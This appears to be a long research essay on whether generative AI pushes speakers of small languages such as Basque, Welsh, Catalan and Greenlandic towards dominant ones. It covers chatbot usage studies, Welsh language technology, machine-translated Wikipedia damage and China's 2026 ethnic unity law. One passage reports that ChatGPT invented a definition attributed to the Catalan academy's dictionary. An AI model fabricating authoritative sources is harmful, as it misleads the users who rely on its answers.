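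Conversation logs record which languages people use without relying on their memory. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 regular users per country, used software to identify the language of each conversation, and compared the results with estimates of the languages people speak in each country and with models' test scores. In Asia and Africa, people used English far more than its share of speakers would predict. Languages the models handled badly were especially rare in the conversations.

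This pattern would appear if bad answers drive people to English, but schoolwork could also produce it. Schoolwork was the most common use in two-thirds of the countries, and it was more common in poorer countries. Many African and Asian countries teach in English from secondary school on, so the homework questions pupils paste in will be in English. Early chatbot users probably also knew more English than their neighbours. The data covered at most 250 users for all of Spain, so they could hardly show whether Basque speakers used Basque.

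Some people may respond to AI's poor quality in their language by not using it at all. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that AI adoption is 20% lower in countries where poorly supported languages predominate than their demographics, wealth and internet access would predict. A Basque speaker who gives up on chatbots and writes her own letters in Basque loses a useful tool, but she doesn't use Basque any less.

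### Whether quality is the reason

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Access to Realized Affordances*, interviewed 42 undergraduates at three universities, one each in China, Japan and Mongolia. Students in Mongolia more often switched to English or another language, saying that the answers in Mongolian were less satisfactory. Students in Japan could use the same global systems but mostly stayed in Japanese, which has far more text online. This is the most direct support for the friction argument, although it rests on self-reports from a few students at one Mongolian university. Mongolian is also the main language of its country, and students there use it for almost everything else, which Tibetan or Basque speakers cannot always do with their own languages.

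What speakers expect of an AI system can affect their choice of language as much as their experience of using it. *Beyond Bilingual* cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which multilingual people avoided languages that they did not expect a conversational agent to handle, and changed how they spoke after it had failed to understand them. If this is typical, people could keep avoiding a language after AI improves in it. Someone who stopped using Basque with a chatbot in 2024 because its answers were poor would not see any later improvement.

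The conversations in *Beyond Bilingual* also show people changing language for reasons unrelated to quality. Each student chatted for five minutes about university life and then for five minutes about local food and culture. The share of messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish rose from 15% in the first conversation to 24% in the second, although the model was the same. The change of topic probably caused the increase, but with so few students it could be due to chance. The food conversation also always came second, when some students had already seen that the chatbot answered in whichever language they used.

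Twenty international students who studied entirely in English behaved similarly. They wrote 99% of their messages about university in English, compared with 87% of those about food and culture, for which some used Urdu, Punjabi or Spanish. Anyone looking for signs of displacement in chat logs therefore has to compare conversations on the same topics, because a rise in Spanish could simply mean that people had begun to use the chatbot for work.

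Students who described themselves as more familiar with AI changed language less often during the conversations. This is a weak hint that they had made a habit of using one language with AI, as Abellà fears Catalan students will, but the analysis covers only 35 people and does not show which language that might be.

One experiment has tested how people react to an assistant that is worse in one of their languages, though participants could not choose which language to use. For *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) paid 32 bilingual writers to each write two advertisements for the wildlife charity WWF, one in English and one in Spanish. The writers could use an assistant built on a small Llama model, which was worse at following instructions and generating persuasive text in Spanish. Half wrote in English first and half in Spanish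 first.

The writers who started in English asked the assistant for English drafts 28 times in total. Those who had used the Spanish assistant first asked for only 10, although the English assistant was the same for both groups. The writers who started in English also used the assistant more when writing in Spanish. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people judge an assistant as a whole, so a poor impression in one language reduces their use of it in the other.

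With 16 writers in each group, a few enthusiasts among those who started in English could account for much of the difference. But the result suggests that poor performance in one language may put people off using AI in another, a possibility the friction argument leaves out. A woman who finds a chatbot's Basque clumsy may decide that chatbots are no good and write her next Spanish letter without one too, so Spanish would gain nothing from the chatbot's poor Basque. She may also react differently from the writers, because she probably knows that the chatbot works well in Spanish, whereas they had only just started using the assistant.

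### What English on screens did to children's Icelandic

Even if people change language on a screen, this may not affect the language they speak elsewhere. The linguists Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir and Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson led a University of Iceland project that looked for such an effect between 2016 and 2019. At the time, children in Iceland were watching videos and playing games in English from an early age, and many Icelanders feared for Icelandic.

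The project's researchers surveyed a random sample of the population, from three-year-olds to the elderly, about how much English and Icelandic they heard, read, spoke and wrote, on digital devices and elsewhere. They then tested a smaller group in person on vocabulary and grammar in both languages. Children encountered English early, but mostly listened to it and seldom spoke it. Those with more exposure to English tended to know more English words, and the effects on their Icelandic were small.

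The study's findings are reassuring about screens alone, but less so about minority languages. An Icelandic child speaks Icelandic with parents, teachers and almost every other child, so English competes with it mainly on devices. A Basque child may hear Spanish on a tablet, in the playground and from one of her parents. The study shows that a language used in nearly every offline setting can withstand a great deal of English online, but it can't show what happens when the same language dominates both online and offline. Chatbots could also have a larger effect than the project found because, unlike videos, they reply, so a child who uses one in English practises speaking or writing it.

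### How young people choose a language online

Researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbots, and the results show how often young people who know a minority language write in another one. *Gazteak, sare sozialak eta informazioa 2025* (2025), by the Basque government's youth observatory, Gazteen Euskal Behatokia, draws on two surveys of people aged 15 to 29, each with more than 2,000 participants. It reports that 43.6% use Basque on social networks, more than in earlier years, but only 8.9% use it more than any other language. Spanish is the main language for 77.7% and English for 12.5%.

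On social networks, English leads Basque by the widest margin among teenagers. At ages 15 to 19, 14.5% mainly use English and 8.1% Basque, while at 25 to 29 the two are almost level. Basque use varies even more by place than by age. In Gipuzkoa, where Basque is strongest, 17.5% mainly use it, compared with 2.3% in Álava. These figures include people who know little Basque, and they leave out WhatsApp and other messaging services. The observatory did not ask why people chose a language.

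Surveys in Wales and the Dutch province of Friesland did look for reasons. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *The use of Welsh among children and young people* (2025) describes six focus groups and a questionnaire that 1,612 people aged 11 to 21 answered in early 2024. Just over 40% of respondents called themselves fluent in Welsh. The sample was not random, so the comparisons within it are more useful than the totals. *Language use of Frisian bilingual teenagers on social media* (Jongbloed-Faber, Van de Velde and colleagues, 2016) uses a questionnaire that 2,267 pupils aged 14 to 18 completed in class in the winter of 2013–14.

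The audience had a large influence in both places. Among young people who had learned Welsh at home, 76% used it at least half the time when texting family and friends who speak Welsh, but only 48% did so when writing content for the internet. They mentioned having friends who use English and wanting to reach more people. Several said that a whole chat group switches to English if one member prefers it. In Friesland, the language pupils spoke with their friends and the attitudes at their school helped predict whether they used Frisian online. Social media researchers use the term "context collapse" for when a post reaches relatives, classmates and strangers at once, so the writer looks for a language they all understand.

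A larger audience in the minority language can change this calculation. Accent Obert counts more than 1,200 people who regularly publish in Catalan on social media. In 2025, when chatbots were already in wide use, their posts increased by 31% and their views by 72%. The figures exclude posts in Spanish, so they do not show whether Catalan's share grew.

Confidence in writing also affected whether pupils used Frisian online. Of the Frisian pupils, 55% said they could speak the language well but only 15% said they could write it well, and those who wrote it better used it more. Still, 87% of the pupils who grew up speaking only Frisian at home used it at least sometimes on social media. They often spelled words as they sound instead of following the official spelling. The researchers think this informality made Frisian easier to write and led people to write it who would never have written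 a letter in it.

Habit is harder to separate from the other causes, but it shows in conversations where those causes should not matter. About 30% of the young people who had learned Welsh at home said they always or mainly speak English with their brothers and sisters, even though no strangers are listening and nobody has to spell anything. The Commissioner wants more work on fluent speakers' tendency to switch to English by default.

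Some Welsh respondents found English easier because autocorrect works better in it, but they gave this reason less often than friends and audience. One of the most common answers was that English was simply "easier", which could refer to the keyboard, the writer's own Welsh or habit. The Commissioner adds that many young people wrongly assume that using Welsh online is difficult or impossible, and better tools do little for people who do not know about them.

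### How a chatbot differs from a group chat

Several of these reasons should matter less with a chatbot. Users don't have to accommodate an English-speaking friend in the group or worry about losing followers. Ara's figures showed that most Catalan speakers change to Spanish when someone answers them in it, but a chatbot that replies in the user's language doesn't trigger that habit. Users also won't be laughed at for misspellings, which should help Frisian speakers who have never learned to write their language. However, the students in *Beyond Bilingual* reported being equally comfortable changing language with a chatbot and with a person.

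If people treat a chatbot like a friend who knows Welsh, those who learned the language at home should mostly write to it in Welsh. They may instead treat it like a search engine, and the Welsh survey suggests that they would then use Welsh less. Only 2% of respondents always or mainly used Welsh to search for content online, compared with 6% when they wrote content themselves. A search has no audience, so people probably search in English because they expect to find more, and the same expectation could lead them to ask a chatbot in English.

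The choice of language also affects the quality of a reply more with a chatbot than with a friend. A chatbot may answer a question about the French Revolution less well in Welsh than in English, whereas a bilingual friend knows the same amount in either language. Teenagers who write Frisian as it sounds could be especially disadvantaged, because models learn mostly from text in standard spelling. A reply in perfect Frisian might even make some of them more self-conscious about their own.

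How a service presents itself can have a large effect. Three-quarters of the Welsh respondents would not ask for a service in Welsh unless it was obvious that they could have one. The most common reason they gave was not wanting to be a nuisance. That worry does not apply to a chatbot, but some also thought there was no point in asking, and that reason still applies. 39% said they would accept an appointment in Welsh if a medical practice offered one, while only 17% always or mainly used Welsh in health services at the time. Answers to hypothetical questions tend to be optimistic, and many respondents had been offered a service in Welsh and used English anyway. A greeting in Welsh would probably bring some speakers back to the language, though fewer than the survey suggests.

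### An experiment that would separate quality from preference

Comparing users in ordinary life can't show how AI quality affects language choice, because people who write to chatbots in Basque also tend to know the language better and like it more. *Beyond Bilingual* illustrates how such comparisons can mislead. In the conversation about university, students who talked to a Llama model wrote 24% of their messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish, compared with 3% for those who talked to GPT-5.5. But the students used whichever model was available that day, so the groups may have differed from the start.

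An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning the quality of the AI's Basque. Researchers would recruit people who speak both Basque and Spanish, test their proficiency in each, and ask which language they would rather use for certain tasks. All participants would get the same chatbot app for two months, with a greeting in both languages and equally good Spanish. Half would get Basque answers as good as the Spanish ones. The other half would get Basque answers from an older model, which are no worse than what people used a year or two ago. Random assignment would make proficiency and preference about the same in both groups, so a difference in how much Spanish they used would be due to the quality of the Basque.

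Among people who can do a task in Basque and would rather do so, that difference is the marginalisation that Chang defines. The experiment could be fairly small if the effect is large. With p₁ as the share who switch to Spanish when the Basque is worse and p₂ as the share who switch when it is equally good, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

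The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% significance level. If 40% of people switch when the AI's Basque is worse and 25% switch when it is better, each group needs about 150 people. If the shares are 30% and 25%, each group needs about 1,250. A study the size of those in Aruba and Curaçao would miss either effect more than half the time.

After two months, the researchers could give everyone the better Basque version of the chatbot. If people who had switched to Spanish returned to Basque within weeks, the problem would be temporary and better models would solve it. Abellà's argument requires that they keep using Spanish out of habit even after the Basque improves. The researchers should also count how often people use the chatbot at all, since Biswas and colleagues' result suggests that some would use it less in both languages. They should report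 separately on people who only slightly prefer Basque, since those are the people who would switch because of worse answers in Uriarte and Sperlich's game.

AI companies could learn much of this from data they already have. When Google added support for Basque, Catalan and Galician to Gemini in November 2025, it could have measured how the same people's language use changed, and compared that with the change among users of a language whose support stayed the same. Even if the model's Basque did not improve that day, the comparison would still show whether people write more Basque after a company announces support for it.

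## What language tools and machine-written text have done to small languages

Governments and universities have been building tools for small languages since before chatbots, so there should by now be some evidence on whether such tools get people to use a language more. Wales is the best test, because its government has funded them since 2018 with the stated aim of increasing the daily use of Welsh. The government has published long lists of what it paid for and some figures on downloads and visits, but nothing that links the tools to more spoken Welsh.

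The evidence that machine-written text does harm is stronger, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia is the clearest case. But the harm there was to written text and perhaps to the models trained on it. No study has yet shown that machine-written text changed how people speak a small language.

### What Wales built

The Welsh Government's two main targets for 2050 are a million people able to speak Welsh and a rise in the share of the population that speaks it daily, from 10% in 2013–15 to at least 20%. Its 2018 technology plan was meant to help with both. By mid-2024 the government had invested £2.5 million in this work, according to Government Transformation's *New Welsh government language partnership with OpenAI*. That is less than £5 for each Welsh speaker in the 2021 census.

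Much of the work went to Bangor University. The Welsh Government's *Welsh Language Technology Action Plan Final Report* describes a transcription program called Trawsgrifiwr, a voice assistant called Macsen, and synthetic voices with northern and southern accents. Bangor also trained a speech model to recognise Welsh and English within the same sentence, because many speakers mix the two and most speech models are designed for one language at a time. By February 2024, volunteers had recorded 156 hours of Welsh for the Common Voice collection. Bangor later adapted Meta's Llama 3 model to Welsh and published more than 440,000 matching pairs of Welsh and English sentences.

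The government releases almost all of this under open licences and encourages companies to use it. Catalonia's AINA programme, to which Wales has supplied data, works the same way. Te Hiku Media, by contrast, restricts who may use its Māori recordings.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Cosine

Bangor was working with OpenAI before the government signed any agreement. The university wrote tests of GPT-4's Welsh that covered points where English habits cause mistakes, such as answers to yes/no questions. Welsh has no all-purpose word for "yes", and speakers usually repeat the verb of the question instead.

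In June 2024 the Welsh Government announced a data partnership with OpenAI in *ChatGPT learns Welsh* (2024). Just over five months later, its *AI and the Welsh language* (2024) said the partnership had so far focused on sharing open data. The government's summary of its work in 2024–25, *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), adds one concrete result, the use of OpenAI's technology to transcribe handwritten Welsh documents for a joint project with the National Library of Wales.

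According to the summary, anyone, including OpenAI, can use the technology the government funds, so the company could have taken much of the material without an agreement. The partnership's effect on ChatGPT's Welsh is unknown, because the government gives no test scores from before and after it, and models have improved in many small languages without such partnerships.

In September 2026 the government reached a similar agreement with Cosine, a London company. It will give Cosine data, resources and expertise to improve the Welsh of its Lumen model (Stubbs 2026, *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*). The headline of Peters's *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again* (2026) refers to the OpenAI deal two years earlier. TelcoTitans' *Vodafone joins UK rivals to create sovereign AI model* links Lumen Sovereign, a version Britain could run without relying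 on foreign companies, with government, healthcare and defence. If those sectors adopt Lumen, Welsh speakers will encounter it mainly at work. After three months, it is too early to expect results.

Microsoft's Copilot also supports Welsh now, and the translation company DeepL added it in January 2026. DeepL put the number of Welsh speakers in Wales at over 890,000 (Price, 2026, *Welsh language launched on leading global AI platform*), while the census counted 538,300. The higher number probably comes from a household survey, which tends to find more speakers than the census. A company deciding whether to support Welsh would find that number more encouraging.

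### How much people use the tools

The table shows some figures the government has published on use. Most come from its final report on the 2018 plan. The map figure comes from its summary for 2025–26, also titled *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

| Tool | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Office for Welsh-medium schools | 78,086 | Users whose menus appear in Welsh by default |
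| Cysgliad, a spelling and grammar checker | 12,586 | Downloads from May 2020 to early 2024 |
| DarllenCo, a reading platform for children | Just under 40,000 | People who "benefit" from it |
| Welsh Wikipedia (Wicipedia) | 108 million | Page views in 2023, up from 51 million in 2018 |
| Welsh-language online map | Over 1 million | Unique visits in 2025–26 |

The largest change in what people see on their screens came from a default setting that now gives pupils in Welsh-medium schools Office in Welsh. The government presents this as a way of removing friction, and it probably works better than relying on pupils to change the language themselves. But the 78,086 users did not choose Welsh, and the government does not say how many switched back to English. That number would be easy to collect and would be a better measure of preference than the total. These pupils were also already studying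 in Welsh, so the setting protects a domain the language already had.

People downloaded 5,032 copies of Cysgliad in the first two weeks after it became free, 40% of all downloads in almost four years. Even if every download over the whole period went to a different person, the software reached only about one Welsh speaker in 43. The Welsh Wikipedia attracted more readers, but its number of articles grew faster, from 101,008 to 279,643, so views per article fell by nearly a quarter.

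Helo Blod, the Welsh Government's free translation service for businesses and charities, translated 614,645 words from English into Welsh in 2024–25 and checked 29,318 words that customers had written in Welsh, according to the annual report *Cymraeg 2050* (2026). The translations put more Welsh on signs and websites, which may raise the language's status, but customers submitted about 21 words in English for each word they had written in Welsh.

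A service in Welsh can also have few users. In Pembrokeshire, where about one resident in six speaks Welsh, people can use an online council account in Welsh or English. The council's *Welsh language Standards Annual Report 2024-25* records 792 users of the Welsh version and 79,826 of the English one, so Welsh accounts for 1% of the total. Both grew over the year, but English grew faster. Some Welsh speakers may have opened an English account years ago and kept it out of habit rather than preference.

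Some language tools affect spoken Welsh directly. People who are about to lose their voice to throat cancer or motor neurone disease can record it with a Bangor service called Lleisiwr and keep speaking Welsh through a synthetic copy. The government also paid for 16 bilingual voices for children who rely on a device to speak. Few people need these tools, but a child whose device spoke only English could not speak Welsh.

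Language tools seem more likely to have a wider effect in meetings. Welsh speakers often switch to English when one colleague does not understand Welsh. Wales worked with Microsoft to add a channel for interpreters to the video-meeting program Teams, which can now also transcribe Welsh and English at the same time. The colleague can then follow while the others keep speaking Welsh. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes a similar practice in the government's press office, where staff transcribe ministers' Welsh interviews and share them in translation with the whole team. Such tools address the social reason for switching languages, which a better chatbot does not. It is not known how many meetings have stayed in Welsh because of them.

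### Whether people speak more Welsh

None of these figures measures daily speech. A national survey in 2019–20 found that about 10% of people spoke Welsh daily, roughly the same share as in 2013–15. The survey came too early to be a fair test of whether language tools affect daily speech, because the technology plan was less than two years old and chatbots did not yet exist in their present form.

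The census recorded a fall in the number of Welsh speakers from 582,400 in 2001 to 538,300 in 2021, and there will be no comparable figure until the next census. The Annual Population Survey gave a higher number, 828,600, for the year to March 2025, and its recent results have suggested a decline. But its interviewing methods have changed, and the UK's statistics regulator has suspended the figures' accredited status. The survey's results are therefore weak evidence for or against language tools.

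In 2021, 45% of children under five living with a couple spoke Welsh when only the mother spoke it, compared with 34% when only the father did. The government's trials with parents who know Welsh but don't use it with their children use toys and music, and focus particularly on fathers. The trials don't include chatbots, but a tool that reads bedtime stories in Welsh alongside a hesitant father would be easy to test in the same way.

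*AI Plan for Wales* argues that AI can make it easier for more people to use Welsh in everyday life. That may well be true, but the Welsh Government's largest commitments are in other areas. *Miliwn a Mwy*, the draft strategy it published on 1 December 2026, proposes that at least half of six-year-olds should attend Welsh-medium schools by 2050. In 2024–25, just under a quarter of children in reception classes, a year younger, were learning through Welsh. UNESCO has adapted Wales's guidance on bilingual websites and apps for other countries, according to the Welsh Government's *UNESCO highlights Wales' global leadership in supporting languages in the digital age*. Those countries will have to find out for themselves whether following the guidance increases language use.

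### Irish and Aranese

Irish has had good speech tools for longer than most small languages. ABAIR, a group at Trinity College Dublin, built the speech recogniser that makes the fewest errors in Irish, and it has also built synthetic voices for the three main dialects. Separate voices matter because a single standard one would sound foreign in much of the Gaeltacht, the areas where Irish is still a community language. ABAIR has used the voices in software for learners and in a communication system for children who cannot speak.

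The Irish census records the ability to speak Irish separately from daily use. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of people who said they could speak Irish rose from about 1.76 million to 1.87 million, while the number who spoke it daily outside school fell from about 73,800 to 72,000. Better tools did not prevent this small decline, though it might have been larger without them. Most speech tools for Irish serve learners, and the figures show that the number of people who know a language can rise without an increase in the number who use it, as in the Basque Country.

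Aranese, the Occitan of the Val d'Aran, is at a much earlier stage. Linguatec IA presented its Aranese tools only in November 2026, so there has been no time to measure their use. The valley would be a good place to do this because it has so few speakers. Researchers could ask a large share of them which language they use now for messages and official letters, and ask the same people again in two years.

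### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic, and most Greenlanders use it every day. The Greenlandic Wikipedia began around 2003 and had some 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language in Copenhagen, took over as administrator in about 2021. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Wehr found people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the articles. He thought perhaps one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed.

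A growing number of the articles came from machine translators. Someone would translate a text, see that the result looked Greenlandic and paste it in, without being able to tell whether it made sense. The errors ranged from bad grammar to meaningless strings of letters, and one article gave Canada a population of 41. Greenlandic is especially hard for such programs because it builds long words out of many parts, so a single word can express what takes a sentence in English. A small amount of training text will contain few of the possible words.

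Wehr deleted most of the articles, but the problem continued. He concluded that nobody in Greenland wanted to write for the site, and in 2025 he asked Wikipedia's language committee to close it. The committee agreed, citing the nonsense that AI tools had produced and the risk that it would misrepresent the language.

The closure probably did little harm to Greenlandic speakers, because few of them seem to have read the site. Its errors posed a greater risk to language models. Wikipedia offers its whole text for download, and developers like to train on it because the large editions are well edited. FineWeb2 showed that in many small languages, Wikipedia and Bible sites also supply most of the available web documents. A developer who does not know Greenlandic cannot easily tell that its Wikipedia is worse than the Danish one. The errors of one translation program can then become training text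 for the next, which someone may use to write more articles.

Judah found that neither Google Translate nor ChatGPT could count to ten in correct Greenlandic at the time. That fits the theory that bad articles in the training data caused the errors, but a model trained on too little Greenlandic might fail in the same way. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the bad articles and compare the results.

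### How far the problem extends

Greenlandic is one of several languages affected. Volunteers on the Wikipedias of four African languages told Judah that an estimated 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. His magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. These estimates cover a handful of Wikipedia's more than 340 editions.

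People were writing encyclopedia articles in languages they did not know before AI made this easy. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia, largely by changing English sentences to look like Scots. This took him years, but with machine translation someone could do similar damage in weeks, and in a language whose words they could not look up.

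Small Wikipedia editions with active speakers have fared better. Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers. They use their Wikipedia to write about modern subjects, and fluent speakers check the articles. In Wales, the National Library used AI to help create more than 1,000 articles about people in film and television in 2025–26, and people edited the results. Unlike the Greenlandic edition, these editions have people who know the language well enough to reject a bad sentence.

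### Spanish constructions in models' Catalan

Catalan has plenty of good text and many fluent writers, and models seldom produce nonsense in it. They make a subtler mistake, writing Catalan with Spanish grammar. In Spanish, "I have seen the teacher" is "he visto al profesor", where "al" combines the preposition "a" with the article "el". Standard Catalan usually omits the preposition, as in "he vist el professor". A model trained on far more Spanish than Catalan may include it anyway.

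In a study for the journal *Linguamática*, researchers led by Thomas Brochhagen at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona measured how often language models make errors due to Spanish influence. Ara's *I have seen the professor* (2026) reports that they tested six models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on 160 sentences with eight constructions where people are often unsure which preposition to use, or whether to use one. Models trained on several languages made errors due to Spanish influence in 55% of cases and errors with other causes in 4%. Models trained on a single language made errors in 27%.

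The researchers picked constructions that cause trouble, so the 55% doesn't measure how many sentences would be wrong in an ordinary Catalan letter. Ara also gives no score for people on the same sentences. The result for the single-language models is more surprising. If they learned only from Catalan text, they probably picked up some of the non-standard forms from Catalan writers, many of whom also speak Spanish every day. If so, models strengthen a change that was already under way. Other differences between the two groups of models would weaken the comparison, and single-language models are usually smaller.

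When Irish-language models lack a word, they tend to give the English one an Irish spelling. Vanmassenhove's *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites a study by Castilho and colleagues that calls these inventions "Lazy Gaelicisations", and adds that Irish speakers often do the same.

Mireia Almena, one of the Pompeu Fabra researchers, expects models' errors to affect how people write in Catalan more than in Spanish or English, because there is less Catalan text online to counteract them. That is plausible, but the study tested models, not their users. Learners seem most at risk, because they are the least able to tell that "al professor" is not standard.

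Users who ask ChatGPT whether a word is correct may also get a false answer. The Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the academy that sets the standard for Catalan, found that ChatGPT invented entries from its dictionary. *Do you have questions about standard Catalan?* (Ara, 2025) reports that when asked for the correct Catalan name of the card that frames a picture, ChatGPT answered "passepartout" and gave a definition supposedly from the academy's dictionary, which has no such entry. ChatGPT has 1.2 million users in Catalonia, by its own estimate. The academy is working to make its dictionary and grammar easier for AI systems to find. This should help more with single words than with prepositions, which few people would think to ask about.

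### What happens when AI polishes a text

Even a text without errors can lose traces of its author when a model rewrites it. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) summarises research in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts were more alike in complexity, and it was harder to predict an author's age, gender, politics or personality from them. In related work, asking models to write as different people did not remove the sameness.

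This research did not test minority languages, so any conclusion about them is an extrapolation. The risk is clearest with dialects. Welsh speakers in the north say *rŵan* for "now" and those in the south say *nawr*, and both are correct. A model trained on more examples of one than the other may replace the rarer word when it edits people's emails, and readers could no longer tell where the writer comes from. English has so many writers that most of its variety would survive somewhere, but in a language with a few thousand regular writers, the same tool could affect much of what they publish.

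Researchers can easily miss this loss. Vanmassenhove points out that they often compare one text by a model with one by a person. The model's text may have the richer vocabulary, because the model was trained on text by millions of writers. The loss appears only when researchers compare a thousand texts by models with a thousand by different people.

### How rare forms disappear

The loss can grow if developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of Welsh writers use *rŵan* and 80% use *nawr*, and that nothing else in a sentence indicates which one fits. A model trained on their text would give *rŵan* a probability of about 20%. But services often run models at a "temperature" below 1, a setting that makes likely words even likelier. At a temperature of 0.8, the odds of *rŵan* against *nawr* change like this:

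new odds = (old odds)^(1/0.8)

The odds of *rŵan* fall from 0.25 to 0.18, so its share drops from 20% to 15%. If the next model is trained only on this text and generates text at the same temperature, the share falls to 10%, and further rounds reduce it to 6%, 3% and 1.4%, without anyone deciding to remove the word.

Chance does the rest, even at a temperature of 1. If a form occurs in a share p of sentences, the probability that it is missing from n new sentences is:

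P(missing) = (1 − p)^n

A word that occurs once in 10,000 sentences has a 14% chance of being absent from a collection of 20,000 sentences. In a collection of two million, the chance is practically zero. Small languages have small collections, so they lose rare words sooner. A later model trained only on a collection that lacks the word cannot recover it.

Vanmassenhove and her colleagues observed such a loss in French in 2021. Translation programs used the masculine *président* more often than the feminine *présidente*, and when the researchers trained programs on earlier programs' output, the plural *présidentes* vanished altogether. French has plenty of text written by people, but the experiment retrained the programs only on machine output. Vanmassenhove assumes that minority languages lose more this way. The arithmetic and the simulation of low-resource languages in *Position* support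 her assumption, but neither is evidence from a language community.

Including human writing in the training text limits this loss. In the Welsh example, if half of the training text in each round still came from the original writers, the share of *rŵan* would settle at about 15% instead of falling towards zero. If only a tenth did, it would settle at about 3%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse when developers added machine-written text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Developers normally keep their old collections, so complete loss is less likely than the experiments with the worst results suggest.

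Small languages are less protected from machine-written text than large ones because they have less human-written text, and a few people with a translation program can soon produce more than the language's writers do. Vanmassenhove cites research which found that a substantial part of the multilingual web is already machine translation. Developers would have to filter it out, and for Greenlandic they would need someone who can read the language. Contact with people also helps models keep language varied. Vanmassenhove describes experiments with invented languages in which models working with each other settled on less varied languages than people did, and the difference shrank when people and models worked together.

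### When a standard or an imperfect text helps

Losing variety does not always harm a language. Sourati and colleagues accept that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak a dialect. Many small languages also owe much of their written use to a standard that reduced local differences. William Morgan's Bible of 1588 gave Welsh a common form for prose, and travelling schools used it in the eighteenth century to teach a large part of the population to read. The Basque academy began to set a unified written standard in 1968. Some speakers found it artificial, but it let schools in all the Basque provinces share textbooks, and without it Basque-medium education would have been far more expensive. A chatbot that writes standard Basque to a child from Bermeo has much the same effect as her schoolbook.

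The argument is weaker as an answer to concerns about interference from a dominant language. The Basque academy debated its standard in public and could revise it when speakers objected. Nobody agreed that Catalan should adopt Spanish prepositions, and the models in the Pompeu Fabra study were moving away from the Catalan standard. Standards have also coexisted with dialects because people learned the standard at school and kept speaking their dialect at home. If people come to use voice assistants at home, a model's standard could influence speech there in a way that schoolbooks seldom did. This is a good reason to follow Bangor and ABAIR in building voices for several dialects.

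Imperfect text can also help a small language if speakers write it. Teenagers in Friesland spell Frisian as it sounds, and the result is a living written language, though no corrector would accept the spelling. Their mistakes reflect how they speak, whereas readers could learn nothing about Greenlandic from the mistakes on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, because those came only from a program's failures.

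A rough machine draft is useful when a fluent speaker has time to correct it, as with the Welsh film articles. Without that correction, a small language is probably better off with less text. A developer building Greenlandic language tools would get more from the news publisher Sermitsiaq's archive of professional translations than from any number of articles that no Greenlander had read.

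## Whether states use AI to press minorities to assimilate

China is the best documented case of a state that limits minority languages in school while supporting AI that can interpret them. A law that took effect on 1 July 2026 makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching throughout the country. State laboratories are developing models that can interpret text in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. A company in Lhasa, the capital of Tibet, has launched a chatbot that works well in Tibetan but will not discuss the Tibetan national anthem.

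A government can use AI to replace a minority language, for example by giving pupils a tutor that speaks only Mandarin. It can also use AI to monitor what people write in the language for forbidden opinions, or control what a model says in it. Replacement moves people to Mandarin directly, but the other two uses require AI that works well in the minority language, because a program that can't understand Tibetan can't detect forbidden opinions or express official ones in it.

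### What the ethnic unity law requires

China's legislature passed the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026. Most of its 65 articles are about building a shared Chinese national identity. The main rules on language are in Article 15 of the official text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国民族团结进步促进法* (2026):

- Schools use Mandarin as the basic language of teaching. The state is to promote Mandarin among children before they start school, so that they have a basic command of it by the end of compulsory education.
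- Government offices work in Mandarin. Where another law requires a document in a minority language, the office must also issue it in Mandarin.
- Offices, companies and associations that need to use both languages in public must give Mandarin the more prominent place.

The same article commits the state to respect and protect the learning and use of minority languages, and to support their standardisation and their use in computing. This commitment is weaker than the one to Mandarin. Nobody may obstruct a citizen from learning or using Mandarin, but Article 15 contains no matching ban for Tibetan or Uyghur.

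The law requires news outlets, publishers and internet services to carry reports that promote the shared identity. Parents must teach their children to love the Communist Party and the Chinese nation, and must not instil ideas harmful to ethnic unity. Neither of these articles of the law mentions a language, so newspapers may still publish in Tibetan and parents may still speak it to their children. The law therefore affects language transmission indirectly, through the Mandarin that children learn in preschool and school and may bring home.

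Article 31, on the internet, supports the use of AI and other technology for exchanges between ethnic groups. It also requires internet companies to stop and delete posts that undermine ethnic unity, keep a record of them and report them to the authorities. The law gives ethnic hatred and discrimination as examples of such content but does not define it further. Bitter Winter, an online magazine critical of China's religious policy, read the draft of this article as a basis for AI surveillance. The article mentions AI in the clause on exchanges, not in the duty to find and report posts, although a company with millions of users could hardly meet that duty without software.

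### The government's reasons and the critics'

Li Hongzhong, a vice-chairman of the legislature's Standing Committee, introduced the draft on 5 March. *关于《中华人民共和国民族团结进步促进法（草案）》的说明* (Li, 2026) gives five reasons for the law. It would put President Xi Jinping's ideas on ethnic affairs into effect, strengthen the sense of one Chinese nation, and help minority regions share in the country's development. It would also give ethnic policy a firmer legal basis and protect national unity and border security in an unsettled world.

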